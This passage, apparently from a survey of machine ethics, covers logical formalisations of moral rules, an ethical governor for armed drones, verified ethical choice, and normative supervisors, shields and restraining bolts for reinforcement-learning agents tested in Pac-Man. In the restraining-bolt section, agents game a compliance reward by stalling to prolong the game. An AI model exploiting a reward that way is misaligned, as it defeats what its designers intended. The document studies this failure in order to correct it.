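| 5. Unwelcome necessity | not formalised | not formalised |

The first condition holds in both versions because the prover cannot derive a prohibition on switching or pushing. If the designers had included a rule against any action that kills someone, both actions would have failed it.

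For the second condition, either action prevents two deaths and causes one, a net gain of 1 if we count each death once. The actual formula adds up the gains and losses at every moment up to a chosen time limit, so the limit has to be late enough to include the benefit.

The third condition depends on an obligation to save Paul and Petra, which the designers supply. Under a rule of the calculus, an agent intends to fulfil this obligation if it has the obligation, believes that it does, and knows what situation it is in. The prover cannot derive any intention to kill Piet.

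The fourth condition separates the two actions. To test whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit still follows. Without Piet, switching the trolley still saves Paul and Petra, so his death is a side effect. Pushing no longer saves them, because there is nobody to push, so the program counts his death as a means and rejects pushing. This check took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing.

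Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means far from perfect, and note that it becomes less intuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects. It can also misclassify ordinary cases. Suppose a fire chief sends a firefighter into a burning house, and the firefighter rescues a child but suffers burns. If we delete the firefighter, nobody rescues the child, so the program would count the burns as a means to the rescue. But the test should remove only the burns, and the rescue would have gone just as well without them.

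The evidence that the formalisation works is also limited. The two cases come from a set of 19 trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues had given to human participants, whose choices fitted the doctrine. Conditions 1 and 3 are also hard to check because they require that no proof exists of a prohibition or a bad intention. No procedure can always establish this in a logic this expressive, and a prover that runs out of time has not shown that the action is acceptable.

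Observers cannot apply the doctrine just by watching what a machine does, because the doctrine depends on intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, and only the other complies with the doctrine. Checking compliance therefore requires access to the system's intentions and prohibitions. Such access is fairly easy to get for a planning program with an explicit goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible for a system that only takes in data and produces actions, because asking the system what it intends would mean trusting its answer.

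Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the group has also used the calculus to model virtue ethics and giving in to temptation. The 2017 formalisation could not represent uncertainty, and *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a way to represent it in the calculus.

### A governor for armed robots

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Later supervisors sit in a similar position, between a trained agent and its actions.

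The governor allows an attack only if the proposal passes a series of checks:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No active prohibition applies.
3. At least one active rule requires an attack.
4. Some choice of weapon and firing position keeps the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit, which is higher for more important targets.

The third check makes the system more cautious than most military rules would require, because the lack of a prohibition is not enough to justify firing. Two people must authorise any change to the rules that encode the laws of war, while the rules for a particular mission are easier to change. Each rule also has a plain-English description, so the operator can learn why the governor blocked an attack.

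Arkin's prototype uses very little deontic logic. Each rule has conditions written in ordinary propositional logic, such as "the target is identified and is near a cultural landmark", and a label that makes the rule a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions always prevail over obligations because the program checks them first. The program also estimates casualties only for attacks that the rules allow.

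The researchers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose main program proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In the other, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a firing position that would spare both buildings and allowed the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

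These scenarios show how the rules work, but not that the robot would comply with the laws of war. The weapon statistics and the limits on civilian harm were hypothetical, and the drone had identified its targets correctly before the governor ran. Arkin's group acknowledged that reliable identification in battle was a major assumption. If the robot mistakes mourners for soldiers and no protected site is nearby, nothing in the rules would make the governor block the attack.

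### What a verified choice guarantees

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to a robot's "consequence engine", which simulates the likely results of each available action and then selects one by a set of safety and ethical rules. Model checking, a technique for verifying software, covers every situation a model allows, not just those that researchers try in a demonstration.

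*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to machines such as unmanned aircraft. The highest level of the machine's software is an agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The designer gives the agent an ethical policy for ranking its plans. Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

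According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the group's test systems include a smart home, a robot that watches a person approach a hazard, and an unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel. To see what a proof involves, suppose the aircraft can land at one of three sites. Landing at a closed airfield would break an aviation rule, landing in a field with power lines would damage property, and landing on a busy road would endanger people. The policy ranks these outcomes in that order, from least to most serious.

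The agent believes each of the three sites is either available or unavailable, which gives eight combinations. The model checker runs the agent's program through all eight and looks for a case in which the agent chooses a worse site than necessary. If it finds none, the designer knows that the agent never chooses the road when it believes the field or the airfield is available. Test flights could miss a combination in which the program fails.

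However, the proof depends on the agent's beliefs. If the camera fails to detect children playing in the field, the aircraft may land among them without violating the proved property. The aircraft may also miss a fourth site that nobody included in its plans.

The proof also does not show that the ranking is right. If the designer had mistakenly ranked damage to property as worse than danger to people, the model checker would prove that the aircraft chooses the road over the field. *Formal Raising* (2026) therefore describes the result of Dennis and colleagues as a guarantee relative to a specified policy. The guarantee is still useful in an argument about ethics. If the aircraft lands on the road, investigators can concentrate on its beliefs and its policy, provided the model was accurate and the program has not changed.

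Researchers have begun to apply such methods to other kinds of systems. *Formal Raising* reports that Priya and Rao used a deontic logic that includes time to check loan-prediction software and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

### One case, several moral theories

Felix Lindner, Martin Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel designed HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") so that a designer who is unsure which moral theory to build in can compare the theories' verdicts. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) explains that HERA represents a situation as a graph, with arrows from actions to their consequences. Each moral principle is a logical formula, and an action is permissible under the principle if the formula is true of the graph. HERA is available as a Python package with several principles already written. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation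 of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds the rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

The principles that Lindner and colleagues have worked with include these four:

- **Act utilitarianism:** choose the action with the best total consequences.
- **The Pareto principle:** reject an action only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none.
- **Least bad consequence:** choose the action whose worst consequence is the least bad.
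- **Double effect:** the doctrine described above.

We can apply them to the two trolley cases, treating each death as a separate and equally bad consequence and comparing each action with doing nothing.

| Principle | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | required | required |
| Pareto principle | permitted | permitted |
| Least bad consequence | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden |

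Act utilitarianism requires both actions because one death is better than two. The Pareto principle permits them but also permits doing nothing, since each option is worse for somebody. Under the third principle, the worst consequence is one death whatever the agent does, so the options tie.

All four principles permit switching, so a designer can allow it without choosing among them. For pushing, the table shows which theory the designer would have to reject, but gives no reason to reject it.

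The verdicts also depend on how someone draws the graph. If we represent the deaths of Paul and Petra as a single consequence, "two people die", then doing nothing has a worse consequence than switching or pushing. The tie disappears, and the third principle requires both actions, although the situation is the same. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* raises the related concern that a person has to build the causal models in advance and the agent cannot revise them when it learns something new.

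### Traffic law for automated vehicles

An automated vehicle has less need for a moral theory in most of its decisions, because legislators have already written the rules of the road. But they wrote them for human drivers, with many exceptions and vague terms. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) translates traffic rules into defeasible deontic logic to deal with both problems, using an overtaking rule from Queensland, Australia, as its example.

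Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right. A simplified version of the law might have three rules, where l stands for "the vehicle overtakes on the left":

- r1: ⇒ O¬l (do not overtake on the left)
- r2: turning right, safe ⇝ l (if the vehicle ahead is turning right and it is safe, overtaking on the left is permitted)
- r3: clear gap ⇒ safe (a clear gap counts as safe)

The designer ranks r2 above r1. If the vehicle ahead is turning right and the gap is clear, the prover derives "safe" from r3 and then uses r2 to block the prohibition, so the vehicle behind may overtake it on the left. If legislators later add another exception, the designer can add a rule without changing r1.

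The vague term "safe" causes more trouble. Before the prover can use r3, somebody has to decide how many metres or seconds make a gap clear, and the answer may depend on speed, rain and the width of the road. A manoeuvre that is legal under a two-second threshold might be illegal under a three-second one, and the statute contains neither number. Courts can settle such questions after an accident, but the vehicle needs an answer beforehand.

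*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports that other researchers have written parts of the German traffic code in linear temporal logic. That logic suits rules about sequences, such as signalling before changing lanes, but an exception generally has to be written into the formula it limits. The paper itself keeps the rules in a separate component that any automated vehicle can consult, however it makes decisions.

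Encoded rules can also be used to test vehicles. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a framework that automatically checks automated vehicles' behavior against Queensland's traffic rules. It also argues that we should be able to question an automated vehicle on the same grounds as a human driver. This requires the vehicle to share drivers' understanding of the rules, which may go beyond what the law specifies.

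### How many of these machines has anyone evaluated?

For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* still described theirs as the only systematic review of the field.

More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable. About half of the others tested the machine against a standard, and the rest offered a formal proof. Tolmeijer and colleagues record logical proofs for the work of Arkoudas and colleagues and the work on double effect, model checking for the work of Dennis and colleagues on ethical choices, example scenarios for Arkin's work, and no evaluation for HERA.

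Testing is difficult partly because the field has no agreed benchmarks. A researcher can compare a machine's decisions with public opinion, the judgments of ethicists or the law. But majorities have approved of slavery, ethicists disagree, and the law permits most lies. Tolmeijer and colleagues don't think these problems rule out testing, since most everyday tasks involve no deep moral dilemma. They recommend collecting, for each area of work, typical cases on which its experts agree. Only about a quarter of the papers they surveyed dealt with a specific area.

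Newer surveys cover more recent systems. Krah and Tröschel updated the survey of implementations in *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (2026). Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, organise the field by where a machine's ethical guidance comes from, how it reaches decisions and how researchers evaluate it. They aim for a representative overview rather than a complete one, so their lists cannot show what share of machines anyone has evaluated.

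Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically. For the rest, people had to prepare at least some of the input by hand, so testing these machines does not show whether they could recognise an emergency or a refusal themselves.

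## How does a logical supervisor filter a trained agent's actions?

The normative supervisor is a module that checks a trained agent's possible actions against a norm base before the agent acts. Most of the machines in the last section needed people to prepare their input, and few were thoroughly tested. The supervisor needs less of this preparation and has been tested more thoroughly. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented the first version in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* in 2021, and a year later published a fuller account with tests on thousands of games of Pac-Man.

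### Where vegan Pac-Man came from

The ban on eating ghosts comes from Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, who wanted an agent to learn a rule without being told it. The agent receives example games in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts. It infers which rewards would explain that way of playing, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, and trains one policy on those rewards and a second on the ordinary score. A third component selects which policy makes each move. This component typically learned to use the first policy whenever a ghost was scared and the second at all other times.

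Over 100 games, the policy trained on the examples ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,268.5 points. A player that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. Noothigattu and colleagues generated the examples with an agent that lost 1,000 points for each ghost it ate and moved at random 3% of the time, so someone had already written the rule down as a penalty. They note that in real applications the examples would have to come from people.

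The combined agent also has a setting between 0 and 1 for how much the examples matter relative to the score. At 0.215 or below it ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A designer could hardly have guessed that threshold without running the games.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) takes the idea to be that Pac-Man behaves ethically insofar as it does not eat ghosts. This is a thin sense of "ethical", since eating a video-game ghost harms no one. The experiments can show whether an agent obeys a rule, but not whether it would recognise a good rule. Neufeld and colleagues kept the maze, the two ghosts and the ban on eating them, but stated the ban explicitly.

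### From the state of the game to a move

Their agent first learns to play for points by Q-learning, without any norms. During a game, the supervisor then takes part in every move:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves that the walls allow.
2. A translator turns this information into facts and adds the rules that are relevant to the current position.
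3. SPINdle, the prover for defeasible deontic logic, derives which moves are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those moves from the list.
5. The policy picks the move with the highest Q-value from the rest.

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. If Pac-Man moves north and the ghost moves south, they meet in row 4 and Pac-Man eats the ghost. The theory for this position contains three rules that matter:

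- **vegan:** ⇒ O¬eat (do not eat the ghost)
- **range:** Pac-Man at (2, 3), ghost at (2, 5) → near-north (the ghost can reach the cell to the north)
- **north:** scared, near-north, O¬eat ⇒ O¬north (if eating the ghost is forbidden, so is moving north)

The first rule gives O¬eat. The two positions are among the facts, so the second rule gives near-north. All three conditions of the third rule now hold, so the prover derives O¬north. If the policy assigns a value of 250 to moving north, 90 to moving west and 80 to stopping, the agent would go north without supervision but goes west with it.

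The third rule links two prohibitions to express the constitutive norm that moving north counts as eating the ghost. Similar rules cover the other three directions and stopping, since a ghost can also walk into a stationary Pac-Man.

The translator in step 2 is a labelling function, which maps a situation to the facts that the rules mention. These facts are always correct because the game supplies exact positions, but a robot on a real ward could not rely on its facts being correct.

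Including only the rules for the current position keeps the theory small. It rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, with a maximum of 97 milliseconds. The norms are also easy to change. The vegan ban consists of two rules, one for the blue ghost and one for the orange ghost, and deleting the orange ghost's rule makes Pac-Man "vegetarian" without retraining.

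### When every move is forbidden

If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, it may eat one whether it moves or stays. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each available move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory and runs the prover again. This assumption defeats every rule that forbids the move. From SPINdle's log, the supervisor computes

score = rules applied − rules defeated.

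The supervisor passes the move with the highest score to the policy, or several if they tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle of economy in the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. The seventh-century author Kumārila used the principle to settle conflicts between commands in the Vedas by preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

When the norms are all prohibitions, the formula gives the highest score to the move that breaks the fewest rules. Suppose that T prohibitions apply to the available moves and n of them forbid a particular move. If the supervisor assumes that move, the assumption defeats n rules and leaves T − n, so the move's score is (T − n) − n = T − 2n. Rules that apply whichever move the supervisor assumes add the same amount to every score, so they don't change the ranking.

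The result therefore depends on how the designer divides the norms. Suppose the agent is in the corridor, with the blue ghost immediately to its west and the orange ghost immediately to its east. Moving west risks eating the blue ghost, moving east risks eating the orange one, and stopping risks eating either. The table compares a norm base with a separate rule for each ghost and one with a single rule for both.

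| Move | Prohibitions broken, separate rules | Score | Prohibitions broken, single rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| East | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both norm bases forbid exactly the same thing, but the supervisor excludes stopping only when the prohibition is written as separate rules. When it is written as a single rule, all three moves tie and the policy chooses among them.

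Counting the rules separately can favour the more harmful action, though it may be defensible here because stopping exposes Pac-Man to both ghosts. Suppose a care robot can only turn left, which would injure a patient, or right, which would knock over a tray. One rule forbids turning left because it would injure someone, and two forbid turning right, one against damaging hospital property and one against making loud noises. Turning left scores 3 − 2 = 1 and turning right scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot turns into the patient. Merging the two minor rules would produce a tie, and the policy would then choose whichever turn suited its task.

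A count of violations doesn't reflect how serious each one is. The priority levels that Hatschka and colleagues use in answer set programming would solve the care robot's problem, because no number of minor violations can outweigh one at a higher level. Within a level, splitting one norm into several would still change the total unless the designer also split its weight.

### A duty to stand still

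The fallback also lets the supervisor handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still, which has the same form as Forrester's gentle murder. They tested this rule on a position from the log of an earlier game. One scared ghost was directly east and the other was just around the corner to the north-west, so no available move complied with the ban.

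The new norm base needs two kinds of rule. The first says that an obligation to make a move that counts as eating a ghost brings with it an obligation to eat the ghost. The designer ranks these rules above the ban, so that the ban is defeated whenever the supervisor assumes such a move. The second is the new duty itself, eat ⇒ O(stop). The supervisor then tries each move in turn:

| Move | Ban on eating ghosts | Duty to stand still |
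|---|---|---|
| West | broken | broken |
| East | broken | broken |
| Stop | broken | kept |

Stopping is now the only recommendation. The ban remains in the norm base, and the supervisor still files a report of the violation.

The test covers a single position, and the duty applies to the same move as the violation. If the duty were to apologise on the next move, the supervisor would need a record of what had happened. It can keep one by adding a fact that persists for the rest of the game, as Neufeld and colleagues did when they tested permissions.

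### What happened in 1,000 games

The main tests compare two policies. The "hungry" policy learned to eat scared ghosts for points. The "safe" policy learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. Each row of the table gives averages over 1,000 games.

| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
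| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

With the supervisor, the hungry policy ate over 97% fewer ghosts and won about as often. Its average score fell by 398 points, about 339 of which were lost 200-point rewards for eating ghosts.

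These are good results for a filter attached after training. But the safe policy without a supervisor ate only 0.067 ghosts per game and scored almost the same as the supervised hungry policy. For this one rule, training an agent that never learns to pursue the forbidden reward works nearly as well. The supervisor's advantage is that a designer can change the rule after training and see why the supervisor blocked a move.

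The vegan test also makes little use of defeasible logic. No two rules in that norm base conflict and the ranking is empty, so a few ordinary if-then statements could have removed the same moves. The tests with permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations make more use of the logic.

Some violations remained, as Pac-Man still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games (0.043 per game). According to the supervisor's logs, Pac-Man nearly always ate a ghost because it was trapped between two. Once in 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped it in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues argue that these are the only positions in this maze with no compliant move. Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without breaking any rule. If both enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared only after Pac-Man has moved, so the supervisor has no reason to forbid the move.

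The number of test games matters when judging these results. In the first version's vegan test, with the hungry policy, Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 100 games. In a 100-game vegetarian test, it ate one blue ghost, and the researchers added rules that kept it away from risky places, which seemed to solve the problem. But in 1,000 games with a better-trained agent, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra rules.

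### When the policy does not know about the rules

The supervisor changes which moves are available, but the policy still uses Q-values learned in a game without norms. This caused little trouble in the vegan test but a great deal in the next one.

Pac-Man can avoid eating ghosts if it never eats the power pellets that make them scared. Neufeld and colleagues therefore wrote a "cautious" norm base that keeps Pac-Man out of the cells with power pellets. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, with an average score of 28. An "over-cautious" version closed off whole regions around the power pellets, including ordinary food that Pac-Man needs to win, and Pac-Man lost every game.

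The over-cautious result was inevitable, but the cautious one was not, because Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet. The losses occurred partly because the forbidden cells created new dead ends where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and partly because the policy kept recommending the blocked move. When the supervisor removed that move, the next-best one was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood in front of the power pellet until the game had changed enough for the policy to recommend another move, or until a ghost caught it. An agent trained under the rule could have learned a way around the pellet. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* brings the supervisor into training.

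The permissions caused a different difficulty, as Pac-Man committed more violations with them than under the plain ban. Under an "all-or-nothing" norm base, Pac-Man had to avoid ghosts until it ate one, after which it could eat any number. Under a "switch" norm base, it could then eat only ghosts of the same colour. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts under "all-or-nothing", and committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts under "switch". Under the plain ban, it ate 43 ghosts, so it committed at most 43 violations.

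Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the learner responded to the extra rewards it received after a first violation, and so got into more positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That would be a serious flaw in any norm base that relaxes a rule once an agent has broken it. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because chance alone could easily produce 12 or 14 more violations in 1,000 games. It also holds only if the agent was still learning while the permissions were in force.

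### Shields

Engineers working on safe reinforcement learning had already developed a similar filter, called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety requirement in linear temporal logic, such as "the tank never overflows", and a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

Before the agent starts, a program models the agent and its environment as players in a game. It works out every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield then allows only moves that are certain to lead to another such state. It can either give the agent a list of safe moves or replace an unsafe move after the agent chooses it.

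Their water tank example shows the difference from the supervisor. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the agent wants to open the valve. A supervisor that checks only the next second allows this, because the level can reach at most 97 litres. A second later, the level may reach 99. The agent must then either keep the valve open and risk an overflow, or close it too early. The shield prevents this by blocking the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres.

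If the agent starts in a safe state and the model is right, a shield always leaves at least one safe move. It also blocks no more moves than necessary under that model. In four test domains, including a simulated car and the video game Seaquest, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed during training, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of it.

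But the guarantee fails if water can enter faster than the model says, and in some environments no policy is certain to be safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each move's risk with that of the safest move. A move is allowed if

δ × (its risk) ≤ (the lowest available risk),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 1%, the shield allows moves with a risk of up to 2%. If even the safest move has a risk of 20%, it allows up to 40%. The safest move is always available, so the agent never gets stuck. Unlike the supervisor's score, this measure takes account of how likely a violation is. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues this line of work.

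Shields work less well when norms are more than safety limits. Neufeld and colleagues point out that linear temporal logic cannot properly express a duty that arises from a violation, such as the duty to stand still. A designer who changes a norm has to compute a new shield, whereas the supervisor reads the current norm base at every step. An ordinary shield would also have to allow for the ghosts' worst possible movements, so it might have to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets whenever the ghosts could later trap him, much as the cautious norm base did.

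### The same task in answer set programming

Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with an answer set programming solver and kept the rest of the supervisor's software. In the vegan game, their version ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for the original, and won 91.2% of games instead of 90.7%. It took 6.7 seconds on average instead of 10.1. The difference in speed is clear, but the other two differences are small enough to be due to chance.

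The vegetarian comparison is misleading because its figures for the original supervisor come from a preliminary run of 100 games. Against those figures, the new version seemed to spare more blue ghosts but win fewer games. In the later 1,000-game test, the agent under the original supervisor ate no blue ghosts and won slightly fewer games than under the new version, so there is no sign of a trade-off between obedience and winning.

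Another test used a "weak vegan" norm base, which gives the solver real conflicts to resolve. Pac-Man's highest-priority duty is never to eat the blue ghost. It also must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost, and after eating one it must stop for a move. On average, Pac-Man ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game. It won 89.9% of games, and the extra rules did not noticeably slow the solver.

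### Planning several moves ahead

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) keeps the supervisor's flexible norm base but adds planning ahead. The program searches for a "policy fix", a change to the trained policy that minimises future violations. It scores plans for the next k moves by their worst outcome across everything the ghosts might do. Among tied plans, it chooses the one closest to the policy's own ranking of moves. The agent makes the first move of the chosen plan, and the program then plans again.

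With k = 1, this is essentially the supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues. Larger values of k let the program avoid traps without needing rules about dangerous places. The table shows the results for the vegan norm in a larger maze with four ghosts, and each row covers 1,000 games. The program looked at the cells up to five steps from Pac-Man.

| Moves planned | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
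|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 81% | 2,581 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 78% | 2,023 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 83% | 2,126 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 85% | 2,156 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 88% | 2,212 | 0.03 |

Planning six moves ahead instead of one cut the number of ghosts eaten to a third and raised the share of wins above that of the unrestricted policy. In the smaller maze that Neufeld and colleagues used, the agent already ate very few ghosts when planning one move ahead, and planning further ahead mainly raised the share of wins, from 91% to 95%. The average computing time in Pac-Man stayed within 54 milliseconds.

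Strict obedience can leave an agent with no acceptable plan, so in their experiments Adam and Eiter subtract penalties for violations from the expected reward. They set the penalties high enough to outweigh the reward for any single action. This lets the agent act even when every plan violates a norm, but it again turns the norms into quantities in a sum, and a designer has to choose the penalties well.

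Foresight mattered more in a second game, Gardener, where an agent crosses a grid of 100 by 100 cells and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. The agent has to move at every step, so it can't wait for a frog to leave. Without norms, it killed 4.0 plants and 2.8 frogs per game. Planning one move ahead reduced this to about 2.0 plants and 1.2 frogs, and planning six moves ahead reduced it to 0.9 and 0.6. Planning six moves ahead took 1.4 seconds per move instead of 0.3. Also widening the program's view from three cells in each direction to five raised the time to 6.5 seconds per move, but the agent killed no fewer plants or frogs.

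## Can an agent learn to follow norms during training?

A supervisor that filters a trained agent's moves cannot change what the agent has learned. An agent that encounters the norms during training can account for them when it plans, and could learn to avoid positions where every move breaks a rule.

### Learning to predict violations

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* introduced norm-guided learning in 2022. The theorem prover judges the agent's actions during training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for these verdicts. It compares actions by violations first and by points second. Suppose Pac-Man has three moves:

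| Move | Expected violations | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | 60 |
| North | 0.05 | 200 |
| East | 0.9 | 400 |

Under a strict ordering, Pac-Man goes west. The designer can instead set a threshold, say 0.1, below which differences in violations are ignored. West and north then tie on violations, and Pac-Man goes north.

Neufeld (2024) explains in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that the first version could not determine which of two non-compliant actions was worse, so it failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld shows this with a game called the Travelling Merchant, in which a merchant crosses a map, gathering wood and ore to sell at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape or give up the goods.

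Suppose the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must give up its goods. When the bandits attack, it has already broken the first norm, and fighting would also break the second. If the prover reports only whether an action complies, fighting and surrendering look equally bad, so the merchant fights and keeps its goods. Neufeld's remedy, violation counting, scores each action by the number of violations it commits, so fighting gets −2 and surrendering −1. Because the agent predicts the total over time, it can also weigh one violation now against several later.

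The prover remains useful because it can combine bans with counts-as rules. But running it after every step of training is slow, so Neufeld also builds a "normative filter", a function that replaces the prover and makes training much faster. The count gives all violations equal weight, as the supervisor's score did.

### What temporal logic leaves out

A prover that checks single steps misses norms that extend over time, such as a duty to reach the market by sundown. Linear temporal logic can easily describe deadlines with the operators □ ("always"), ♢ ("eventually") and U ("until"), but none of its formulas expresses an obligation. If d stands for "the merchant is in a dangerous area", □¬d means only that the merchant is never in one, not that it ought to stay out.

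A designer can instead describe what compliance would look like, but this goes wrong when one duty depends on the violation of another. Let a stand for "bandits attack" and u for "the merchant gives up its goods". Compliance with both of the merchant's duties is then

□¬d ∧ □((d ∧ a) → u).

If the merchant is never in a dangerous area, the condition in the second half never holds, so that half is automatically true. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to □¬d, which leaves out the duty to surrender. One of the failed repairs of Chisholm's four sentences had the same fault. Neufeld adds that temporal formulas are also poor at representing strong permissions, duties that depend on other duties, and counts-as rules.

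### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes several temporal formulas and gives the agent a separate reward for satisfying each one. Keeping the formulas separate prevents one duty from subsuming another.

However, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that agents trained this way on conditional norms got stuck in cycles. An agent complies with "do not take wood from trees" whenever it is not at a tree, so it earns the reward at almost every step and can earn more by making the game last longer.

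Their worked example starts with the merchant in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree on the way to the market. Gathering a resource brings 50 points and selling it brings 100. The rule forbids taking wood, and each compliant step brings a reward of r. A reward that comes k steps later counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ = 0.9. The merchant can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
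| Take only the ore and sell it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Take the wood as well | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stay with the bandits, making 15 hopeless attempts to escape | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

The first plan beats the second only if r exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103. It beats the third only if r is less than about 60. No reward meets both conditions, so the merchant will either take the wood or waste its time. Rewarding it only when it stands at a tree and leaves the wood alone would not help much, because that would give it a reason to visit trees.

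Neufeld and colleagues reverse the method with a normative restraining bolt, which describes violations and punishes them. If the agent loses p points for taking the wood and gains nothing for complying, the first plan is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ and staying with the bandits is worth −50γ¹⁵, so staying is worse whatever p is. Any punishment above 103 points protects the tree. The idea comes from Alan Ross Anderson's reduction, with a number in place of the sanction s.

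### Turning a norm into a punishment

Each type of norm has its own violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm:

| Norm | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| When β holds, do α | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Once β holds, keep α true until the deadline δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Once β holds, achieve α before the deadline δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

A program converts each formula into an automaton, which tracks how close events have come to a violation. For the duty to reach the market by sundown, the automaton enters a waiting state when the merchant is at home. If the sun sets before the merchant arrives, the automaton signals a violation and the agent loses points. This check doesn't require running a theorem prover during training. The agent can observe the automaton's state, so it can learn to hurry while a deadline is pending.

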